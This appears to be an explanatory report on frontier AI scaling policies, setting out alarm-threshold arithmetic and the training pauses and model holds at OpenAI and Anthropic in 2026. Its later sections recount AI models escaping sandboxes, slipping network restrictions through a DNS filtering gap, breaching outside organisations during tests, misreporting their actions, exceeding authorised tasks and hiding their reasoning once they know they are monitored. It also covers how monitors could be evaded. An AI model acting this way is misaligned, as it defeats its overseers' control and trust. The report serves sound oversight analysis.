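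Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements made after the first stage of training. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score although they came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later training and from teaching models to reason at length. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because the companies split text into tokens differently and test on different data. Microsoft could report a comparable score of 0.819 only because OpenAI let it use the same test data and both companies use the same tokens. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki's warning that near that minimum, smaller improvements will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

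These measures fail in different ways, so a developer is safer tracking several and acting as soon as any one reaches its alarm level. If it can choose the measure after seeing the results, it will be tempted to choose the one that lets it continue.

### From compute intervals to if-then commitments

The first scaling policies set their steps in effective compute. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 called for tests of dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. OpenAI's first framework, that December, called for tests after every doubling, and Google DeepMind's, in May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase. Anthropic also wanted its tests to give a warning while effective compute was still about a sixth of the dangerous level. Since effective compute could grow fourfold between tests, this left room for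 it to grow by a further factor of 1.5 while the tests were running.

These policies also contained if-then commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, explained in a 2024 primer. Each commitment requires specific safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, which the primer calls a "tripwire". For example, once a model can guide an amateur through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer may release it only if determined users reliably fail to get such help, and may store it only where terrorists are very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that can't meet those conditions shouldn't keep the model, so in practice it would have to pause before reaching the tripwire.

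People who expect such models soon and those who never expect them can accept the same commitment, because it requires little beyond testing until a model comes close. A commitment also gives security staff a target and a rough date. But it doesn't limit the size of a step, so a company can promise excellent safeguards at the tripwire and then train a model that goes far beyond it in one run.

In 2024 the three companies' commitments differed in how firmly they tied a capability to a response. OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical. It would release a model only if it was rated medium or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing one only if it was rated high or below. Anthropic set security and misuse standards for each capability level and promised to pause if it couldn't meet them. Google DeepMind listed dangerous capability levels and possible safeguards,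 but chose among the safeguards case by case.

The companies have since revised these frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 version requires safeguards before release for models that reach the high level, and also during development for those that reach the critical level. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version calls for a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptably low, before the company releases a model that has reached a critical level. For models that could automate AI research, it also calls for a safety case before large-scale internal use. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now relies heavily on regular risk reports, in which it describes the dangers of its models and argues that these dangers are acceptable. All three leave more to written judgment than a rule like "test after every fourfold increase" did.

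### How early the alarm must sound

The Carnegie Endowment recommends leaving a buffer, so that safeguards take effect when tests suggest the tripwire is near. The size of the buffer depends on how fast capability grows and how long the company needs to respond.

Suppose the chosen measure doubles every D months, and the company needs T months to finish testing and put safeguards in place. If development continues in the meantime, capability grows by a factor of

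2^(T/D).

If capability doubles every D months and developers need T months to respond, the alarm must be set at 1/2^(T/D) of the dangerous level. With a doubling time of four months and a response time of three, capability grows 2^(3/4), or 1.68-fold, during the response, so the alarm must be set at about 59 percent of the dangerous level.

If capability doubles every two months, it grows 2.83-fold in the same three months, and the alarm must be set at 35 percent.

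If tests understate a model's ability, the developer must set the alarm level lower still. For tests that detect only 80 percent of that ability, it must multiply the level by 0.8. A model may also cross the alarm level the day after a test, so a company that tests every two months should add those two months to the time it allows, making five months in total instead of three.

| Doubling time | Growth in three months | Alarm level | If tests detect 80 percent of ability | If it also tests only every two months |
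|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.30-fold | 77 percent | 62 percent | 52 percent |
| 4 months | 1.68-fold | 59 percent | 48 percent | 34 percent |
| 2 months | 2.83-fold | 35 percent | 28 percent | 14 percent |

Suppose the hypothetical developer judges that a model able to do 160 hours of skilled work on its own would exceed its risk ceiling. Its best model can do 40 hours, and its tests are accurate and frequent. If capability doubles every four months, the developer sets its alarm at 95 hours. It will reach 95 hours in five months and 160 in eight. If capability doubles every two months, the developer sets the alarm at 57 hours and will reach it in one month. Doubling the pace cuts the time before the alarm by four-fifths, because capability grows faster and the developer has to start responding at a lower level of capability.

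An alarm does not help if one training run can jump past it, so the next run should be small enough that the new model lands at or below the alarm level. With a four-month doubling time, the largest safe step is 2.4-fold from 40 hours but only 1.19-fold from 80 hours, so steps have to shrink as models approach the alarm level. If a run might turn out 1.5 times as strong as planned, a developer at 40 hours should plan for no more than a 1.6-fold gain.

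The same formula gives a minimum doubling time. If the developer wants capability to grow no more than 1.5-fold during the three months it needs to respond, the doubling time must be at least 3/log₂(1.5), or 5.1 months. A developer that doubles capability every four months would have to slow down by about a fifth.

The multiplication works for measures that grow by a steady factor, such as task length or effective compute. For an index that rises by a steady number of points, the developer subtracts instead. If the index rises by one point a month, the developer should set the alarm three points below the dangerous level. If log-perplexity were falling by 0.01 a month, a limit of 0.70 would need an alarm at 0.73.

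The doubling time is uncertain. Suppose capability used to double every eight months. If Anthropic's acceleration of 1.1 to 2.9 times applied, the doubling time would now be between 7.3 and 2.8 months, which would put the alarm between 75 and 47 percent. A developer that can't narrow the range should use the lower percentage, because some unnecessary preparation is less harmful than having a dangerous model before its safeguards exist.

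A developer can reduce the margin it needs in two ways. It can build safeguards in advance, so that only a month of testing remains when the alarm sounds. At a four-month doubling time, that raises the alarm level from 59 to 84 percent. Alternatively, it can stop development when the alarm sounds, so that the margin only has to allow for errors in the tests. This works only if the halt covers internal research as well as release.

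### Limits on AI doing AI research

The formula assumes a steady doubling time, but recursive self-improvement would shorten it. If the developer sets its alarm for a four-month doubling time but capability starts doubling every two months when the alarm sounds, a model will reach the dangerous level after six weeks, halfway through the planned response.

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a self-described rough research note, proposes treating AI's ability to speed up AI progress as dangerous in itself. It sets the danger level at AI that makes a company's software progress (better methods and tools, not more chips) three times as fast as in 2020–23. If the compute needed for a given ability used to halve every 12 months, it would then halve every four months, falling eightfold in a year. The note compares this to going from GPT-3.5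 to GPT-4 in a year without any additional training compute.

The company would pause when its pace of progress had doubled, unless it already had strong protections. Double is two-thirds of the dangerous pace, which is triple the original. To avoid reacting to a few unusually fast months, the company would measure progress every two months and look for three years' worth within 18 months. If AI were very likely the cause, one year's worth in six months would be enough. Progress might accelerate too suddenly for these measurements to catch it in time, so the company would also test whether a model can do AI research tasks by itself. A model that can't do five out of ten such tasks, for instance, is unlikely to triple the pace.

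The protections include security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the weights, controls that prevent a misaligned model from corrupting its successors, and an outside body that must approve major decisions. The note also proposes that each company work out how fast it could advance while still having time to repeat its tests, consult outsiders and hear from whistleblowers, and then promise not to exceed that speed. The company could raise the limit by publishing a new policy, and the proposal makes an exception for a less careful competitor. The limit would mainly make a decision to speed up visible, though other companies would at least know what to expect.

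METR's findings at Anthropic are close to Forethought's pause level. Infobae reports a central estimate of twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The comparison is loose because METR measured results on benchmarks against a later baseline. Even so, the range runs from well below the pause level to the danger level, so a company with this estimate could not tell whether it had passed its own pause level.

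A waiting period, like the AI Futures Project's nine-month lag, needs no such estimate. Amodei proposes a law that would bar developers from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models for the model's first 60 to 90 days, and would let an agency extend that period substantially. Anthropic has an experimental 14-day version, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen it.

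The AI Futures Project estimated how long these waits would delay AI progress (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A 14-day wait kept up throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the figures for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. By contrast, postponing one training run by six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low.

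A waiting period gains more time because it applies to every new model. It also gives testers a chance to finish before the model influences its successor. A 90-day wait would cover the three-month response in the earlier calculation, while a 14-day wait would cover less than a sixth.

Waiting periods have loopholes. A company could release many small improvements, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. Anthropic's wait exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides what counts as safety work. The objection is serious because safety and capability research overlap heavily. Outside evaluators could check how staff use the model during the wait, but they would need to see internal records.

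OpenAI would base the limit on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would agree not to go beyond a certain level of capability until they could show adequate safeguards, and then agree on the next level. OpenAI wants the test for passing the first level to be monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. Pachocki suggests developers might have to produce a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The proposal has no first limit or date yet, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes, so it can't yet require any company to stop.

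Lifland thinks limits on research compute are more promising than limits on capability. He thinks the science of risk assessment is so weak that any judgment about which models are too dangerous will be contested. A cap on compute would avoid most of those disputes. He would still give governments the power to block a model, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

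### What should open a checkpoint

As with a risk threshold, the developer should decide in advance which results would let it continue and which would require it to wait, because once training ends, it will have a costly new model and customers who want it.

Capability tests are the usual starting point. The most informative experiment for a weapons tripwire would compare amateurs trying to build and release a real weapon with the model's help to a group trying without it. Nobody can run that experiment, so the Carnegie Endowment suggests substitutes, such as laboratory work on a harmless pathogen that poses similar difficulties. The most common tests are quick sets of questions, which are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them probably can't guide an amateur, but only slower studies can show whether one that does well is dangerous.

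Testing therefore takes longer as models improve. If a company moves from week-long quizzes to laboratory studies, its response time might grow from three months to six while its doubling time falls from four months to two. Capability would then grow eightfold during the response, so the company would have to set the alarm at 12.5 percent of the dangerous level. At that point, actually halting is more practical than widening the margin.

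A safety case combines the test results with evidence about safeguards and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. It is more useful than a list of scores because a reader can find the weakest step in the argument. In 2025 Anthropic argued in such a document that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, and that the same conclusion would hold for some future models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined that argument with access to unredacted drafts. Extending a safety case to future models saves months of work, but only if those models resemble the ones the company studied.

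Outside review can change the conclusion. METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. The policy should specify whose judgment counts when the company and its reviewers disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

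A checkpoint should also require evidence that the safeguards work. Outside experts can try to get forbidden help from the model, steal its weights, or break out of its test environment with a model's help. The developer would approve the safeguards only if these attempts failed. For the catastrophe in the invented case, this evidence may be more useful than another estimate of what the model can do, because the developer could proceed even if the model had a dangerous ability, as long as it had good reason to think it could contain that ability.

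### How reliable the evidence is now

Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when developers are testing or training them, and expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse. A model that knows it is being tested can hide an ability, but it can hardly fake one unless it has memorised the answers. A test that finds a dangerous ability is therefore good evidence that the ability exists, while a clean result is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

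The year-long study described earlier caught 80 percent of dangerous models, and a model it did not flag had a 0.45 percent risk. If the study caught only 50 percent because models knew they were being tested, an unflagged model's risk would be 1.12 percent. That is just above society's break-even risk of 1.07 percent, so the developer should not go ahead even if the study flags nothing.

Reading a model's reasoning is a partial check, because a model that plans to deceive its testers may write the plan down. But OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. If that continues, developers will lose this evidence when they need it to pass the first of OpenAI's proposed thresholds.

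Even ordinary ability has become difficult to measure. METR obtained three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust. If two such estimates differed by a factor of four, a developer whose models' time horizons double every four months could not tell whether its latest model had reached the dangerous level or whether that was still eight months away. The cautious response is to use the longest plausible horizon when judging whether a model has reached that level.

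Staff opinion is easier to collect but isn't much better evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and individual productivity doesn't translate directly into the company's progress.

Outside review can be slow and hard for the public to check. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, long enough for capability to grow 1.55-fold if it doubles every four months. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the causes of the acceleration could show other developers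 how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. His concern is fair, but a second team of reviewers with the same access could check the conclusions without publishing the evidence.

Some critics doubt that any of these reviews can restrain an unwilling company. In his response to Amodei's second essay, thezvi worries that a developer could easily write a risk report that meets the requirements but reveals little. He also says that the companies promised embedded evaluators full employee-like access and have not provided it. Reviews are most useful when the reviewer can see the raw data and can stop the developer from taking the next step.

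More tests help only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose two tests each catch 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 percent of safe ones. If their failures are independent, a model that passes both has about a 0.1 percent chance of being dangerous. If the same models can fool both tests, the chance stays at about 0.5 percent, the same as after the first test. A developer that has already questioned its model at length will therefore usually learn more from having experts attack its containment than from questioning the model again.

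## Deciding to proceed, hold or stop

At a checkpoint, the developer must use the test results and the safety case to decide whether to proceed, hold or give up the model. Holding means stopping certain activities until the developer has fixed or learned something specific. OpenAI and Anthropic announced several holds in 2026, which provide some evidence of how such decisions work in practice.

### Assembling the evidence

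OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a three-stage procedure in which a model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI first trains and tests the model in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally customers get it. During training, when OpenAI knows least about the model's alignment, it relies mostly on containment and monitoring. Once the model has wider access, safety depends more on its alignment.

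None of these stages specifically covers letting a model do capability research. The hypothetical developer would do better to require separate approvals for training, internal use, capability research and release. For each, the team that built the model would write the case for going ahead, and a second team, with the same access and no bonus tied to the launch, would write the case against.

That second team needs a secure place in the company. The Financial Times reported that in July, the month of the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whoever is right, outsiders should be able to find out who is responsible for the evidence.

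Reviewers also need a written argument to challenge. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. The documentation would cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of past incidents. OpenAI treats a full safety case as a goal to work towards, because each new level of capability brings complications that aviation and nuclear power don't face.

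### Who can stop the work

A training run that goes wrong may need to be stopped within minutes, and a board of directors can't meet that quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that by early September, OpenAI had tools meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and to pause the work automatically if staff could not resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic had built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person.

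OpenAI's automatic stop failed on 20 September after a model got past its network restrictions. Staff shut the run down by hand two and a half hours after the alert, instead of the intended 30 minutes, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. A developer should therefore let the staff on duty halt a run without asking permission, and should rehearse manual shutdowns.

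Slower decisions go to committees. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board. The word "may" leaves unclear which decisions these bodies must see and whether a run can continue if they object.

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose a majority of the company's directors. But choosing directors is a slow way to stop a training run, and the directors the trustees choose face many of the same commercial pressures as any others.

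A company must also decide how many objections trigger a hold. Suppose the invented developer has three independent reviewers, who each object to half of dangerous models and a tenth of safe ones. If one objection is enough, the developer holds 87.5 percent of dangerous models and 27 percent of safe ones. If two are required, those figures fall to 50 percent and 3 percent.

At a 2 percent risk, the one-objection rule prevents an extra 0.75 trillion dollars of expected harm. If each false alarm causes a three-month delay, the rule's extra false alarms cost about 7 billion dollars in delayed gains. The benefit is roughly a hundred times the cost, provided that the developer uses the hold to find out whether the model is dangerous. If a single objection ended the project for good, the extra false alarms would cost about 290 billion dollars, and the benefit would be less than three times the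 cost. The advantage disappears if the reviewers all read the same summary and miss the same problem.

One reviewer should therefore be able to put a project on hold but not cancel it. Since some reviewers may never be satisfied, the board needs the power to overrule them. When it does, it should have to give its reasons in writing and disclose publicly that it overruled a reviewer.

### Evaluators inside the company

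Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with them. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo's terms show how much such an evaluator can do. It is putting a team of six into OpenAI for four months, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports. The team will examine four claims:

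- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert the company's safeguards.
- Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did reason about subversion, the company could detect that reasoning.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers about the refusal.

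These protections are valuable, but the terms that thezvi quotes let Apollo publish but not stop anything. If capability doubles every four months, OpenAI's best model could be twice as capable by the end of the assessment as at the start. A developer could give evaluators more influence, short of a full veto, by promising not to pass a checkpoint until it has answered their written objections.

### What a hold should cover

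The scope of a hold should match the danger. If a company fears that customers will misuse a model, holding back its release may be enough. If it fears that the model will escape, it also has to stop training, testing and internal use, at least wherever the model can run code or reach a network. If it fears theft, it should delay training.

Release is the easiest step to hold. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson gave Mills the main objection: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

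The condition for resuming should be a result, such as "a team with full access failed to break out in two weeks of trying". A condition such as "we've done more testing" is much weaker, because a company could meet it even if the tests went badly. Someone who did not design the repair should check it.

When a company begins a hold, it should publish the hold's date, cause, scope and condition for ending. When work restarts, it should publish the evidence that the condition was met and any objections it overruled. It should also state which policy governed the decision. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's SB 53 alongside its own scaling policy, and he worries that a company could keep one document to satisfy the law and follow another.

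### The holds of 2026

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the critical level of cybersecurity risk (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on models OpenAI was preparing for deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

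Rodriguez (2026), a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, says the purpose is to tighten security and run more safety tests, and calls the decision expensive and admirable. Some of the expense is ongoing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent of compute. If everything a company ran carried that overhead, its chips would do about 17 percent less other work. With compute doubling every six months, the company would make up the loss in about seven weeks.

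Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the August repairs were not enough. On 20 September, OpenAI was training a model to find obscure information in a stored copy of the web, without live internet access. When the model's searches failed, it tried to contact a public chatbot, but a proxy blocked the request. It then found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to reach the chatbot. NDTV Profit reports that the model tested the connection with a simple question about France, then sent 18 more requests for help with its task.

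OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. The company stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming (deliberate attacks on its own defences). OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour.

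OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. It announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, teams of OpenAI's agents attacked its defences, escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company repaired the flaws they used. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes its conclusion that it had found no route agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", which is a lower standard than finding no route at all.

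Outsiders had related doubts. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, said a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the patches.

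OpenAI has not said how much the September pause cost it. For the invented developer, an 11-day delay would cost the company about 600 million dollars in gains and society as a whole 3.6 billion dollars. Society would break even if the pause reduced the risk of catastrophe by 0.0035 percentage points, or about one chance in 29,000. A developer that counted only its own gains and losses would need a reduction 14 times as large to break even.

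On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models that users will get, which implies a lower bar for internal ones. When OpenAI described its procedure in November, it still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back.

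Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk training environments, which are the practice tasks it uses for reinforcement learning. Fortune reported that Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters.

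Anthropic's later hold was on pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. Lotz reported that it did not follow a security incident. The hold was still in force at the end of November.

| Hold | What stopped | How long | What had to happen first | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning before deployment, and the largest planned run | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | Tighter security and more tests | Monitoring overhead of about 20 percent of compute |
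| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Up to 11 days, ending 1 October | Gap closed and more red-teaming done | A competitive cost, with no figure |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | Since 28 September, still in force on 18 November | Model meets the company's safety standards | The October launch |
| Anthropic, summer | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Not known | Not known |
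| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model | Until at least January | Better security and alignment, with no published test | A competitive cost, with no figure |

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also released a model that its testers could not vouch for. On 1 September it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the critical level of hacking ability, according to *Path to Astra*. AFP reported that the rollout to selected customers began two days later.

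Rodriguez says the researchers who ran the safety tests found that Astra recognised a test about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it someone was reading its chain of thought. She says the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI "released it anyway". She is summarising the testers' view, not quoting them.

OpenAI promoted Astra at its launch as the world's most intelligent and aligned model. OpenAI's November account of its procedure offers a better defence of the release, although it is about the company's models in general. The company uses several layers of protection, so that if one fails, the others can prevent harm, limit it or alert staff. By that reasoning, a release can be acceptable even if no test proves the model safe. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, also says that the public version refuses advanced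 requests about hacking.

The layers of this defence can fail together. If Astra writes less when it detects that someone is reading, both its monitors and the people testing its alignment have less to examine. Refusing requests about hacking protects against misuse by customers but does little against a model that pursues its own aims.

An inconclusive test leaves the risk where it was, so someone who thinks the danger was small to begin with can still defend the release. If the risk was 0.1 percent for the invented developer, it would be right to go ahead even without the test, but at 2 percent it should hold. A company that proceeds after an inconclusive test should therefore publish the risk estimate it had before the test and explain how it arrived at it.

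Twenty-five days after the Astra rollout began, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because tests had found specific faults. Both decisions may have been right, but a developer that holds a model only when a test finds a fault will favour models that hide their faults well. Developers should also hold a model after an inconclusive test, unless containment or restricted access would keep the risk acceptable even if the model were misaligned.

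### Signs that the procedure is failing

Acting only after an incident is the easiest failure to spot, because each hold begins soon after something goes wrong and ends when the company has fixed that particular fault. OpenAI's August and September pauses both began this way, and the second showed that the first repairs had been too narrow. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a better sign, because the company acted on test results before releasing the model to the public. Anthropic's pretraining delay is also a better sign, if Amodei's account is right.

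A company may also change a threshold, or what crossing it requires, as a model approaches it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth AI Safety Level, a set of safeguards for more dangerous models, by the time it reached the third. It dropped the promise in an October 2024 policy revision and released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the main list of policy changes omitted this one, although a marked-up document on the same page included it. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current policy defined capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete answered that the original promise also covered detailed tests for warning signs, and that these were still missing.

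Anthropic made that change about seven months before it reached the level, so it didn't quite move a threshold after crossing it. OpenAI didn't quite do so either when it rewrote its framework in August, as Astra was nearing the critical level. The timing looked bad, but OpenAI later classed the model as critical, and a spokesperson told Mills that the company's new requirements could slow releases. None of the 2026 holds clearly involves a company redefining a threshold it had just reached. An observer can check for this by comparing dated copies of a company's policy with the dates of its test results.

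Some pauses leave the dangerous activity running. OpenAI's September pause did better, because it covered training, evaluation and tool use together. The hold on GPT-6.1 Astra applied only to its public release. Anthropic's delay covers only pretraining, and Lifland expects a delay of that kind to gain only two or three days. Unreleased models can do a lot in that time. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Signs of such a pause might include a company publishing work by a model it is supposedly holding back, or the next model arriving on its original date.

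A hold without a stated condition can end whenever the company finds it convenient. Anthropic's "at least January" gives an earliest date for resuming pretraining but no test that must be met first. Larger promises have the same problem. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find that out.

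The last sign is a safety decision made close to commercial dates. OpenAI allowed two days between classing Astra as critical and starting the rollout, though it had known for almost four weeks that the model might reach that level. Anthropic's stock-market listing also came shortly before Amodei announced the pretraining delay. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* notes that the company's prospectus listed existential risks to humanity among the dangers to the business, so investors had a general warning. These reports don't show that the listing affected the delay. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its own developer conference, which is evidence that a company can resist commercial pressure.

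Staff are often the only people who can see this pressure directly. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, and several employees told her they fear executives will choose profits over safety. Her sources were anonymous and had reasons to come forward, so we can't tell how common the fear is. A company that wants better evidence could let employees attach signed objections to the decision record and give evaluators the right to read them.

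### Questions to ask about a pause

- Which planned activities stopped, and for which models?
- Could the models still do capability research or use tools inside the company?
- What test result would have kept the hold in place?
- Who could have refused to restart, and did their pay depend on the launch?
- Did anyone outside the company check the repairs before work resumed?
- When did the company publish the start and end dates?
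- How much later did the next capability milestone arrive than the company had planned?

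## Pacing when rivals do not slow down

Suppose a developer decides to wait a year, and a manager objects that someone less careful will take the lead. Amodei made a version of this argument in September, when he wrote that not building AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers.

The argument for going first holds only if the rival is less careful than the developer and close enough to take the step while the developer waits. It also assumes that the developer's own speed doesn't make the rival go faster. People often overlook that going first must also stop the rival from taking its own dangerous step; otherwise, the world faces both dangers.

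### Testing the argument with two developers

The hypothetical developer's next step in capability has a 2 percent risk of causing a catastrophe if taken now and a 1 percent risk if the developer waits a year. The table adds one rival and shows the chance that either company causes a catastrophe.

| What the rival does | If the developer goes now | If the developer waits |
|---|---|---|
| Takes its own step now in either case, at 4 percent risk | 5.9 percent | 5.0 percent |
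| Hurries if the developer does, at 4 percent, and otherwise waits too, at 2 percent | 5.9 percent | 3.0 percent |
| Takes the step only if the developer holds back, at 2 percent | 2 percent | 2 percent |
| Takes the step only if the developer holds back, at 4 percent | 2 percent | 4 percent |

In the last two rows, the market has room for only one such product, so whichever company goes first wins the market and the other gives up its step. When one company slows down on its own, the total risk falls in the first two rows, only moves to another company in the third, and rises in the fourth.

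A rough formula covers the cases in between. Let q be the chance that the rival would take its step during the wait, s the chance that going first would stop it, and r the risk of the rival's step. Let d be the risk that waiting removes from the developer's own step. Going first lowers the total risk only if

q × s × r > d.

With r at 4 percent and d at 1 percent, q × s must exceed one in four. If the rival is as careful as the developer, with r at 2 percent, it must exceed one in two. If going now also makes the rival hurry, raising its risk from 4 to 5 percent, the developer needs a 40 percent chance of stopping the rival, even when the rival is certain to go ahead. The earlier calculation found that a 31 percent chance of a reckless rival justified going now, but it assumed that going first would always stop that rival.

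### How the conditions hold up in 2026

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. This is why he called a six-week delay "very substantial". A company can delay for as long as its lead lasts without being overtaken, but a short delay reduces risk only a little if safety research is slow. If the invented developer's risk halves steadily over a year, a six-week delay would lower it from 2 percent to about 1.8 percent, and a three-month delay would lower it to about 1.7 percent.

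It is harder to establish whether rivals are less careful. OpenAI writes that it increasingly makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A company in that position can't be confident that its rivals are more dangerous than it is.

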